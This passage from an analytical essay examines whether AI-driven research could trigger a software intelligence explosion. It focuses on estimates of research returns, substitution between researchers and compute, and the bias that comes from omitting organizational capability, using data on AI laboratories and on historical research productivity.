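| Growth in labor per year | 2.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Growth in compute per year | 3.7-fold | 4-fold |
| Compute elasticity | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Headcount-fitted return | 1.29 | 2.67 |
| All-input return | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Labor-only return | 0.32 | 0.90 |

Most of the difference in the labor-only return comes from the elasticity. Changing it alone in Ho and Whitfill's calculation doubles the return from 0.32 to 0.64, because it raises labor's weight from 0.33 to 0.6. Using a slower growth rate for labor then raises the return to 0.82, since the same gain in efficiency came from fewer additional researchers. The other two changes add the remaining 0.08.

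With these values, the result is close enough to the threshold that small changes matter. The labor-only return rises from 0.90 to 0.99 if efficiency grows fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold. It rises from 0.90 to 1.8 if a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of research labor, as in Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment.

The slow growth in labor is hard to reconcile with the companies' staff numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at the frontier laboratories grows two- to threefold a year. One could defend 1.6 as growth in ability-adjusted labor, because new hires may be less able or take time to become useful, but the average employee's contribution would then have to fall by about 30% a year, judging by OpenAI's headcount. The elasticity of 0.4 would imply that people account for 60% of the value of OpenAI's research inputs,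 compared with 25% to 41% of its spending. That is possible if researchers were the scarcer input, but the budget alone doesn't support it.

### Can researchers replace compute?

When compute stops growing, the effect of extra researchers depends on how well they can make up for the experiments the laboratory can't run. They might design experiments more carefully, test ideas at a smaller scale or drop weak ideas earlier. Or they might just produce more ideas than the laboratory has the compute to test.

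Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimizing company raises its compute per researcher by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ is exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive a different condition for explosive growth with fixed compute in each case. In terms of r, the conditions are:

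- σ above 1: the all-input return r has to be above 1, because a large enough workforce can eventually do without more compute.
- σ equal to 1: the labor-only return a·r has to be above 1.
- σ below 1: β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Fixed compute otherwise caps research input, however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since a human research team of constant size would then be enough to set off an explosion.

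These cases differ because labor's elasticity changes as the workforce grows. Suppose it starts at 0.33 and the number of researchers rises tenfold with no new compute. Labor's elasticity then rises to about 0.67 if σ is 2.6, but falls to about 0.05 if σ is 0.5. OpenAI's labor-only return of 0.32 is therefore only a starting value. With strong substitution, it would rise toward the all-input return of 0.96, which is still slightly too low for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

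To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They took staff numbers from the data provider PitchBook and wages from financial statements, filling gaps with job postings and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rate, per unit of computation, of the chips each company was probably using. They then regressed the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the wage divided by the compute price, with a separate constant for each company, and took the coefficient as σ.

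The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. An estimate this high would mean that researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried using the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models as the second input. They measured this by dividing research compute by the compute used for frontier training. If a company's research compute and largest training runs both grow tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more at the new frontier scale. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 allowing for data errors. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but zero is well within the margin of error. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

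Both results come from the same pattern of spending, in which compute took a growing share. Computation was getting much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending still rose, as happens when buyers can substitute it for people. But a near-frontier experiment was getting more expensive relative to wages, because frontier models were growing so quickly. If companies were buying experiments, the share they spent on experiments rose because they couldn't use people instead.

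The data do not show which description is right. If raw compute were the right input, adding frontier training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ. The estimate changed completely, which counts against the raw-compute version. But the frontier-experiments version rests on very weak data, because Whitfill and Wu had no history of research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. The number of frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and training compute appears on both sides of the regression, so changes in staff and prices determine σ.

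Even the ratio for 2024 is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model, and 10% to final training runs. That would make the ratio nine to one rather than one to three, although the two sources may define research differently. An error by the same factor in every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

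Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier models grow. They think this condition may or may not hold. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at a much larger scale, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may get better at it.

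Their projection of a tenfold speed-up in 17 months nevertheless uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r without the reduction Ho and Whitfill apply for fixed compute. With a labor elasticity of 0.33, the effective λ in that projection would be 0.46 instead of 1.40, well below the β of 1.01. Progress would then slow from the start, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 46% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would take 6.6 and the third 9.6.

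One argument against this reduction is that better software may also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a frontier model, it may do the same for many experiments. The same chips then support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so both inputs grow together. In that case the threshold applies to the all-input return, whatever σ is. For OpenAI, this raises the relevant figure from 0.32 to 0.96.

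How far this argument holds depends on how large experiments have to be. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithmic advances raise the effective compute of experiments and of frontier training runs in proportion, so the number of experiments possible at the frontier stays the same. A laboratory could avoid this by not training larger or more capable models for a while and using its efficiency gains to run more experiments at the old level. This might help make existing capabilities cheaper, but it is less clear that it would produce more capable systems.

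### Weighting each input by its share of spending

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends the two-input formula by separating the compute used for experiments from inference compute, which runs AI systems as researchers. Growth in research input is then a weighted average of the growth rates of human labor, experimental compute and inference compute, with each weighted by its share of R&D spending. This measure is close to what one would want, but companies don't publish the shares.

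Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues therefore had to assume a growth rate for total input. They estimated that human labor and experimental compute each grew about threefold a year. If these two make up nearly all spending, their exact shares don't matter, because any weighted average of the two rates is also about threefold. But the share spent on inference compute is unknown, and its use in research has recently grown much faster. They guessed that this share was still small and set total input growth at threefold a year. Software efficiency also grew about threefold a year in the estimate they used, so their estimate of the return to research is 1.

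Their test for self-sustaining acceleration is whether a one-point gain in capability leads to a further gain of more than one point. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and a doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points. Suppose one extra point raises research input by x%. With a return of 1, this eventually raises software efficiency by x%, and if efficiency has the same effect on capability as compute, the index rises by 0.065x points. This is more than one point if x is above about 15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than the older one did.

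The observed figure of about 9% comes from a much longer comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point.

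This is probably too high even if the staff did not exaggerate. When people get four times as much done, research input rises less than fourfold, because experimental compute does not become four times as productive. If labor's elasticity is 0.33, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, research input rises only about 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. The average also doesn't show whether the effect of each point is changing, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think it is increasing.

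The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the return to research. If inference compute already had a significant share of spending, research input grew more than threefold, so the return was below 1 and the threshold was above 15%. Faster growth in efficiency would raise the return and lower the threshold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth a year for the whole development process, compared with threefold for the initial training stage alone. Changing only this estimate from threefold to tenfold would double the return and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% from the staff survey but still above the 3% that allows for compute.

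The spending shares would also allow a more direct check. In the same model, the gain in research input per capability point equals inference compute's share of R&D spending multiplied by a number that measures how much improving AI researchers can substitute for running more of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues put this number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on somewhat old data. At 0.3, a laboratory would reach the 15% threshold once about half of its R&D spending went to running AI researchers, but at 0.15 it would fall just short even if all of that spending went to running them.

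## What happens to the estimate when organizational capability is left out?

Leaving out organizational capability makes the return to researchers look too high if that capability was growing, and too low if it was shrinking. If it stayed constant, leaving it out does not bias the estimate, even for a laboratory that would have achieved very little without it.

Organizational capability (O) is the accumulated infrastructure, tools, management practices and shared knowledge that make the same researchers more productive. It is harder to correct for than compute, which has its own line in OpenAI's budget. Engineers who build internal tools are paid salaries, so their work counts as labor. Open-source software is free, and a team's knowledge of which ideas have failed doesn't appear in any budget. Weighting each input by its share of spending, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*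 does, would therefore credit some of O to labor and miss the rest.

### The formula with organization in it

To isolate the effect, set compute aside and put organizational capability in its place in the Cobb–Douglas formula:

I = L^a O^b, with a + b = 1

The same steps as before give the return to doubling both inputs,

r = g_A / (a g_L + b g_O)

and the return fitted to headcount alone,

headcount-fitted return = g_A / g_L = r (a + b g_O/g_L)

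The labor-only return, now with O held fixed, is again a·r. Dividing the headcount-fitted return by it gives the size of the error:

headcount-fitted return / labor-only return = 1 + (b/a)(g_O/g_L)

The ratio b/a measures how much O matters compared with researchers, and g_O/g_L measures how fast O grew compared with the number of researchers. Because the formula multiplies these ratios, a larger b increases the error only if O grew. If O didn't grow, the error is zero whether b is 0.1 or 0.9.

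The Jones law shows why. With O included, it becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ O^(bλ) A^(−β) L^(aλ)

If O is constant, θ O^(bλ) is also constant. An analyst who leaves O out will fit a different θ but get the right exponent on labor, aλ, and therefore the right labor-only return. If O changes, θ O^(bλ) changes too, and an analyst who holds it fixed will attribute the change to headcount.

The table shows how much leaving out organizational capability could change the estimate. It uses Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, 1.1 log points a year for software efficiency and 0.85 for staff. The weights, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI laboratory.

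| Growth of O (log points a year) | What might cause it | All-input return, r | Labor-only return | Headcount-fitted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Rapid hiring dilutes shared knowledge | 2.56 | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| 0 | Better tools make up for dilution | 2.16 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.425 | Tools and clusters improve, but more slowly than staff grows | 1.62 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| 0.85 | The institution keeps pace with headcount | 1.29 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

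The headcount-fitted return is 1.29 in every row because the two growth rates used to calculate it don't change. The labor-only return halves from the top row to the bottom, and falls below 1 once O grows by more than about 0.375 log points (45%) a year. Adding compute to the model would lower all four labor-only figures, so none of them is a forecast.

### What could make it grow or shrink

In the first row, O falls by about 18% a year, which requires the organization's total tools and knowledge to decline. Spreading the same total over more people wouldn't be enough, because the exponent of 0.6 on labor already allows for that. The total could decline if experienced staff leave without writing down what they know, or if new staff add so much code that the shared code base becomes harder to use.

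Rapid hiring makes both more likely. When staff grows by 0.85 log points a year, at least 57% of the people employed at the end of a year joined during it. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reported that OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean hiring about 12 people a day. It also put the average tenure of US staff at around 16 months. Knowledge could easily get lost under these conditions, but neither figure shows that it did. Short tenure also doesn't show that many people were leaving, because at a company that has grown by 0.85 log points a year for a long time, average tenure would be about 14 months even if nobody ever left.

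The second row can describe a laboratory that is changing. Its tools might get better every year while its staff's knowledge of past work gets thinner, with the two roughly canceling out. O also still affects how efficient the software is. Suppose two laboratories grow at the same rate, but one has always had twice as much O as the other. With the table's weights, the software of the one with more O would be about 1.8 times as efficient (2^(0.4 × 2.16)), but an analyst would get 1.29 for both because their growth rates are the same.

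In the third row, O grows half as fast as staff. A better scheduler might let researchers start an experiment in minutes instead of the next morning, and automatic checks might stop a faulty run before it wastes a week. Companies are spending more on the clusters that run these experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most of that money presumably bought computation, which is a separate input. O rises only if the laboratory gets more useful experiments from each chip.

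In the last row, O grows as fast as headcount. This could happen if a laboratory always assigned the same share of its staff to tools and infrastructure, so that doubling its researchers also doubled the team that supports them. This seems a natural assumption for a well-run company, and it gives the lowest labor-only return in the table.

The weights matter too, except when O is constant. In the third row, the labor-only return is 0.97 with a = 0.6, but it would be 1.23 with a = 0.9 and 0.60 with a = 0.3. An analyst needs some evidence on both the weight and the growth rate to tell which side of the threshold the labor-only return is on.

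Tadepalli's headcount-fitted return is more fragile because it starts closer to 1, at 1.07. With the same illustrative weights, the labor-only return would fall to 1 if O grew by only 0.09 log points a year, about 9%. It would be 0.80 if O grew half as fast as staff, and 0.64 if O grew as fast as staff.

Tadepalli's model has a second condition for a software intelligence explosion: AI systems must become able to do a larger share of research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't hold progress back. The return for this condition is 3.45, and its denominator is also the growth rate of staff. If O kept pace with headcount, this return would fall by the same 40%, to about 2.1, which is still well above 1. Leaving out O therefore matters mainly for the efficiency condition. If the simulated returns are roughly log-normal, the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition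 would fall from 56% to about 31% with O growing half as fast as staff, and 16% with O keeping pace.

### Where organizational capability comes from

The labor-only return is based on the assumption that the institution stays the same when more researchers arrive. Whether that is true depends on where the organizational capability (O) came from. The researchers may have built it, the company may have bought it, or it may have come from outside.

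Start with a laboratory whose staff builds its own tools. Suppose each person adds a fixed amount, κ, to O every year, while a fraction δ of the existing stock becomes obsolete:

dO/dt = κL − δO

If headcount grows at a constant rate, O eventually settles at κL/(g_L + δ) and grows as fast as headcount, so the last row of the table applies. Doubling the number of researchers would yield 0.78 doublings of efficiency if O stayed fixed. But the extra researchers would soon build more of it, and once O had caught up with headcount, the gain would be 1.29 doublings. The headcount-fitted return is therefore the right long-run answer in this case.

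O takes time to catch up, though. If headcount doubles once and then stays constant, the gap closes at the rate δ, so with a δ of 0.5 per year, half of it remains after 1.4 years. An analyst interested in the first year should use a number closer to the labor-only return, even if researchers built all of O themselves.

Suppose the company bought its organizational capability, O, for example by paying for commercial software, hiring consultants to reorganize its projects, or acquiring a smaller company with good infrastructure. O then depends on the budget. Because the budget and headcount historically rose together, the return estimated from headcount includes the effect of the extra money. A laboratory that gained researchers without gaining money would get only the return to labor alone, or less if paying them reduced the money for tools. Unlike headcount, total spending could in principle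 capture this kind of O.

The third possibility is that O came from people the laboratory doesn't employ, such as developers of open-source libraries and academics who publish their results. Ho and Whitfill had to leave academic research out of their OpenAI estimate. Some of that research produces tools and methods that make researchers more productive, which would count as part of O, and some produces ideas that improve AI systems directly. A single laboratory's hiring has little effect on the amount of either.

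These origins lead to very different predictions from the same data. Take the third row of the table, where O grew by 0.425 log points a year and r was 1.62, and suppose the laboratory doubles its staff compared with its previous plans:

- If researchers built O, so that it grew half as fast as headcount because of what they did, efficiency eventually rises by 1.29 doublings.
- If the company bought O and its budget for tools doesn't change, efficiency rises by 0.97 doublings.
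- If O came from outside, efficiency also rises by 0.97 doublings, whatever happens to the budget.

The predictions also differ if the laboratory stops hiring. If the laboratory builds O itself, efficiency growth would gradually fall toward zero. If O comes from outside, efficiency growth would settle at b·r·g_O, or about 0.28 log points a year, a quarter of its earlier rate. It would settle at the same rate if the laboratory bought O, as long as the budget for it kept growing.

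Fitting the model can't distinguish these cases, because headcount, O and efficiency follow the same paths in all of them. A perfect historical record of O would correct the labor-only return but wouldn't show how O would have changed if headcount had taken a different path. A mixture of the three cases is probably more realistic. An open-source training library, for example, is useful to a laboratory only after its engineers have adapted it and its managers have paid for machines to run it.

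Organizational capability may also affect headcount. A laboratory with unusually good infrastructure may produce better models, attract more investment and then hire more people. The Stockfish data have the same problem, since promising ideas may attract more tests. The standard remedy is an instrument, which is something that affects progress only by changing research input. An instrument for a private laboratory would have to change its headcount without changing its budget, tools or management.

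### Why more data may not help

If a laboratory published a yearly index of organizational capability (O), an analyst could include it in the fit. This would remove the bias from omitting it, but the estimate might be too imprecise to be useful, because the effects of inputs that always rise together are hard to separate. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

Erdil and colleagues explain it using the US productivity data. Over short intervals, one can approximate the Jones law by a linear regression:

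log(growth rate of A) ≈ log θ − β log A + λ log I

Estimating λ requires data in which research input changes while the level of productivity doesn't, and estimating β requires the reverse. In the US data, the two almost always moved together. If ρ is the correlation between log A and log I, the variance of each estimated exponent is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the series were uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.974 this factor is about 19.5, so the 67 annual observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three observations of uncorrelated series would.

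When research input and efficiency are highly correlated, λ and β are much harder to estimate separately. For the US economy, the standard error was 0.82 on a λ of 1.33 and 2.51 on a β of 5.42, but only 0.056 on their ratio, r, assuming λ is positive. A high λ with a high β fits the data about as well as a low λ with a low β, because both pairs produce nearly the same history. For Stockfish, where tests per day and efficiency were much less correlated, the standard errors were 0.079 on a λ of 0.39 and 0.066 on a β of 0.48.

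The same thing happens with several inputs. Splitting I into researchers and organizational capability gives

log(growth rate of A) ≈ log θ − β log A + aλ log L + bλ log O

Staff, O and compute have probably all risen at AI companies since 2022, and so has software efficiency. If each had grown at a constant rate, their logarithms would be straight lines over time and perfectly correlated, so no number of years of data could separate aλ from bλ. Every row of the table would fit the data equally well, and so would many other combinations of weights and returns.

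Real data would be less extreme but still difficult. If O were added to Whitfill and Wu's 27 annual observations and had a correlation of 0.974 with headcount, the 27 observations would provide about as much information on the two separate exponents as 1.4 observations in which O and headcount were uncorrelated. At that correlation, matching 30 uncorrelated observations would take about 585 company-years. Monthly data would increase the count but would mostly record the same upward trend in smaller steps.

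Omitting organizational capability doesn't matter to a forecaster who expects all the inputs to keep rising together, because the return fitted to headcount is then the right one to use. Separate exponents for each input become important when one input is about to grow much faster than the others, as research labor would if AI automated a laboratory's work. Historical data are least informative about this case because nothing like it has happened.

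If O is left out of the regression and all the inputs grow steadily, the fitted exponent on headcount is λ(a + b g_O/g_L), with the same bracket as in the formula above. Its standard error may be small, because the regression has no second input whose effect must be separated from that of headcount. A precise estimate of the return to headcount is therefore not evidence that O was constant or unimportant.

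### The comparison with the Solow residual

Economists have a similar problem with productivity. They can measure an economy's output, labor and capital, but not its technology. They therefore subtract the contributions of labor and capital from output growth and assign the remainder to technology:

g_TFP = g_Y − α g_capital − (1 − α) g_labor

Here g_Y is the growth of output and α is capital's elasticity, which economists usually infer from capital's share of income. The remainder, called the Solow residual, is the usual measure of total factor productivity. It includes inventions, but also better management, better-educated workers if the labor measure ignores education, and anything else the other terms miss.

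In the Solow calculation, the elasticities of labor and capital come from separate data, so an omitted input inflates the residual. Estimating the return to headcount by dividing g_A by g_L leaves no residual. This method attributes all growth in efficiency to headcount, so an omitted input inflates the estimated return to people instead. A forecaster who then multiplies the number of AI researchers by a million applies that inflated return to each of about 20 doublings.

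An analyst could copy Solow's method more closely by taking the exponents from elsewhere and letting θ grow at some rate g_θ to make the equation fit. With people as the only listed input, the balanced-growth condition becomes

g_A / g_L = λ_L/β + g_θ/(β g_L)

where λ_L is the exponent on labor alone. The first term is the labor-only return, and the second contains everything that raised productivity without appearing in the headcount. This version is more honest about the missing input, but it needs values of λ_L and β from some other source, and existing data on AI companies can't provide them.

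In the productivity literature, the residual depends heavily on what the analyst includes. Erdil and colleagues mention a 2022 model by Charles Jones that adds a term for the misallocation of resources. If workers and capital move to more productive companies, output rises without any new ideas. Attributing that gain to better allocation lowers the estimated growth in ideas, and therefore lowers r for the same research input. Within a laboratory, the equivalent is managers getting better at choosing projects. Differences in the basic data can also change the residual greatly. Two sources that Erdil and colleagues compare put Chinese productivity growth after 1978 at 3.6% a year and at about zero, partly because their figures for China's 1978 output differ.

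Software efficiency is often a residual too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, points out that researchers usually infer it from the gains in AI capability that extra training compute doesn't explain. In the simplest model, capability C equals A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute, so A is C/T. This works if better algorithms help equally at every scale, but the paper cites evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that they help more in large training runs. In the paper's extreme example, C = min(A, T) × T. If A is larger than T, capability is T², and calculating C/T gives T. Measured efficiency would then rise one for one with compute, even if nobody had invented a better algorithm.

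Organizational capability also makes the boundary of A harder to draw. Chan and colleagues count better research management and operations, along with better algorithms and data, among the software advances that could drive an intelligence explosion, which makes them part of the output of research. But a better-managed laboratory doesn't by itself make any model cheaper to train, so the improvement wouldn't show up in the usual measures of A. It wouldn't show up in the headcount either, although it would speed up the laboratory's later work.

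Errors in the two residuals can add up. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for the initial training stage, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Replacing the threefold annual gain with these rates would lower OpenAI's headcount-fitted return from 1.29 to 1.08 with the frontier rate or 0.48 with the small-scale rate. If, under the same illustrative weights, O also grew half as fast as staff, the labor-only return would be 0.81 or 0.36, respectively.

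## How much research output comes from the institution rather than the researcher?

Research output depends on both the institution and the researcher, and the evidence doesn't give a single share that an analyst could apply to AI. Nazi Germany's dismissal of scientists damaged research more, and for longer, than the later bombing of university buildings. But star financial analysts often do worse after changing employers, and heart surgeons get better results at hospitals where they have recently operated a lot. Nearly all of these effects concern the level of output. They suggest that organizational capability (O) has some weight in research, but the bias in a return fitted to headcount also depends on how fast O grows, which is much harder to observe.

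### Ability in groups and their tools

Ship navigation is an example of an ability that seems to belong to a group. One sailor can usually navigate alone on the open sea, but when a large ship enters port, the calculations may be too much for any individual, so a team divides them. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks, while others record them and plot them on a chart. Hutchins observed this work on US Navy ships and described it in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). The Navy replaces team members often, and the ships still reach port, so much of the ability must lie in the charts, instruments and procedures that stay aboard. Hutchins concludes that such a system has cognitive properties different from those of its members.

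People disagree about whether a crew and its instruments can literally think, but an estimate of research returns requires only the weaker claim that the same people would achieve less without their tools and division of labor. Navigation supports that claim, but it is not much like research. The Navy knows in advance what a navigator has to do and can train replacements, whereas nobody can write a complete procedure for finding a better training method.

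François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, applied a similar idea to AI in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's own summary, in which he says that our environment, not our brain, currently limits our intelligence, and that human intelligence is largely external to the brain. If so, a more intelligent AI system would achieve little more until its surroundings improved too.

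As part of his evidence, Chollet argued that people of extreme intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Chollet's premise also doesn't establish impossibility. People built civilization's stock of knowledge, so a larger or more able research workforce could add to it. Civilization also can't explain why one laboratory does better than another, since all of them have access to the same textbooks.

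### What a share of output can mean

If research input is L^a O^b, where L is the researchers and O is the organization, removing either one reduces it to zero. There is therefore no unique way to divide the resulting research between them, much as there is no unique way to divide a rectangle's area between its width and its height.

An analyst can still ask how much research input would fall if O fell by 10%, which depends on the elasticity b, or how much of the variation between laboratories comes from differences in O. The two answers can differ widely. If ten laboratories had the same O, differences in O would explain none of the variation between them, even if b were 0.9. If they had identical researchers but different O, those differences would explain all of the variation, even if b were 0.1. Forecasters need the elasticity, but comparisons between companies usually give the share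 of variation.

### Putting a number on the institution

Economists have several ways to measure what an organization has accumulated. The oldest treats research as an investment. In a 1979 article, the economist Zvi Griliches described a stock of research capital that grows with each year's spending and shrinks as old knowledge loses its value:

R_t = (1 − δ) R_{t−1} + E_t

R is research capital, E is research spending after adjusting for prices, and δ is the fraction of the stock that becomes worthless each year. If δ is 15% and a laboratory spends $100 million in its first year and doubles its spending every year, its research capital over the first four years is $100 million, $285 million, $642 million and $1,346 million. By the fourth year the stock is growing 2.1-fold a year, only slightly faster than spending. The two rates converge under steady growth, so using research capital as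 the input gives the same r as using spending and does not help identify an omitted input.

Much of an AI laboratory's spending buys compute, which experiments use up. Research capital would include the spending on a failed experiment as a lasting investment, which makes sense only if someone remembers why it failed. It would assign no value to free open-source software. It would also not reflect a sudden loss of knowledge when experienced staff leave, because the depreciation rate δ is the same every year.

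Studies of "organization capital" often apply the same formula to part of a company's selling and administrative costs, on the theory that these pay for training, systems and coordination. But an AI laboratory probably pays the engineers who build a better experiment scheduler from its research budget, while its selling and administrative costs include lawyers and advertising. The measure would therefore miss much of O and include a lot of spending that doesn't help research.

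Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen measured management through interviews instead of spending data. Their interviewers asked factory managers how they monitored performance, set targets and rewarded staff, then scored the answers from 1 to 5. A survey of AI laboratories would need additional questions, such as how they choose projects and record failed experiments, because the factory questions don't cover these practices. A company whose score rises from 2 to 4 has not necessarily doubled its capability, so an analyst would need to find out how much each point adds to research before calculating a growth rate for O.

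Anne Marie Knott, a professor of strategy at Washington University in St. Louis, infers how productive a company's R&D is from its financial results. Her research quotient (RQ), described in Insigniam's *How to Boost Your RQ* (2020), is the percentage by which a company's revenue rises when it spends 1% more on R&D. At an RQ of 0.1, a 10% larger R&D budget raises revenue by about 1%. In *The IQ of Innovation*, an Olin Business School interview, Knott compares RQ to IQ because companies with a high RQ solve more problems per dollar of R&D.

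This comparison attributes problem-solving ability to the company, but a high RQ could also come from better researchers, a growing market or the power to charge higher prices. The CFA Institute notes that researchers have struggled to identify what drives RQ.

RQ is also a different quantity from O. Suppose revenue is proportional to (O × R&D)^γ. Doubling O raises revenue, but 1% more R&D still raises revenue by γ%, so RQ doesn't change. RQ would change only if better organization affected how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Revenue is also a poor measure of an AI laboratory's research, because it depends on how much compute the company can get to serve customers, and an internal tool that speeds up research earns nothing until a better product comes out.

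### Harder ideas or worse companies?

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen in many industries, products and firms, and attributed the decline to ideas getting harder to find. Knott used RQ to argue that companies have instead become worse at R&D. *Is R&D Getting Harder, or Are Companies Just Getting Worse At It?* (2017) reports that the returns to companies' R&D spending fell 65% in three decades, despite a 250% rise in the number of scientists and engineers doing R&D.

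*The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity* (Knott and Vinokurova, 2021) recounts that executives were losing faith in industrial research by the late 1960s, and that managers then put more pressure on R&D to show returns.

The disagreement affects the estimate of r. If worse organization made effective input grow only half as fast as measured input, the r of 0.27 for the US economy would double, and better management could reverse part of the slowdown.

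Knott's test uses the company with the highest RQ in each year. If research had become harder for everyone, the highest RQ should have fallen along with the average. In 40 years of data on publicly traded US companies, the highest RQ rose, both overall and within broad sectors such as manufacturing. But as Knott examined narrower industries, from measuring equipment to medical instruments to dental equipment, a decline over time began to appear in the highest RQ. Knott argues that companies use up the opportunities in one industry and then create another with more. For example, the number of electric typewriters in the US peaked at 10 million, while the personal computers that replaced them number 310 million.

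The highest value in a large group is weak evidence for this argument. It can rise because companies have become more different from one another, or because the estimates have become noisier, even if research has become harder for every company.

Narrow industries are the most relevant comparison for AI software, because software efficiency measures progress in a single technology. Knott accepts that the Jones theory might hold within such industries. Inventing new industries can keep an economy growing, but it doesn't make it easier to halve the same compute requirement again.

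Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, took a more direct approach and estimated how US firms' production of new knowledge depends on the knowledge that already exists. They found that it increases with the existing stock and concluded that fishing-out can't explain the decline in research productivity. In the Jones law, however, new knowledge can increase with the stock even while ideas get harder to find. Multiplying both sides of the law by A gives

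dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) I^λ

With research input held constant, the amount of new knowledge rises with A if β is below 1, while the percentage growth rate falls if β is above 0. Both happen for any β between 0 and 1, including the 0.48 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish. If the firms' knowledge behaves like A, the result is evidence against a large β, such as the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy, but not against diminishing returns in general.

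Klüppel and Knott also found that research productivity kept falling from year to year even after they accounted for knowledge and research labor. Worse organization could cause this decline, but so could anything else that affected all firms, such as a change in the kinds of research that paid off.

The best answer to Knott is that research productivity has fallen across a range of fields. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reviews evidence on computer chips, agriculture, health, national productivity and individual firms, and finds considerable consensus about what the data show. Very different organizations do the research in these fields, so Knott's explanation would require most of them to have deteriorated at about the same time. The dispute is still open, and one newer paper is titled *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*.

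### Losing people and losing buildings

The clearest evidence comes from losses unrelated to the quality of anyone's research. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the Nazi dismissal of scientists to estimate the effect of human capital on research output, and the bombing of universities in the Second World War to estimate the effect of physical capital. A 10% loss of human capital lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, but only in the short run.

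A standard deviation measures how widely output varied, so a fall of 0.2 standard deviations is not a fall of 20% and doesn't give an elasticity by itself. But both effects are in the same units, so their ratio suggests that the short-run elasticity of output with respect to human capital was about four times that for physical capital. A university with enough money can rebuild a laboratory within a few years, but a department that has lost its best scientists may struggle to attract others.

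This result suggests that output depends more on people, but it doesn't separate their contribution from the organization's. The dismissed scientists took with them their knowledge of colleagues' work and of which ideas had failed, and O includes such shared knowledge. The dismissals therefore reduced L and also reduced O by an unknown amount. They do show that the surviving parts of the institution, such as its name, buildings and remaining routines, were not enough to restore output.

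*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) measured how much one scientist contributes to the work of others. The study identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, and followed 5,267 of their coauthors on the faculty of US medical schools. It matched nearly every coauthor with a comparable scientist whose own eminent collaborator had not died. It counted each scientist's papers per year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

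After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% compared with the control group. Part of this fall came from the loss of joint papers with the star. Excluding those papers, output fell by about 5%. The losses grew over time, became statistically significant after three or four years, and showed no sign of recovery. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors could keep using the star's last ideas for a while, and that many would not be affected until they next applied for a grant.

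The stars had an average of 47 coauthors each, so a 5% loss for each coauthor adds up to the independent output of about two and a half coauthors. The star's own output is lost as well, but the headcount would fall by only one.

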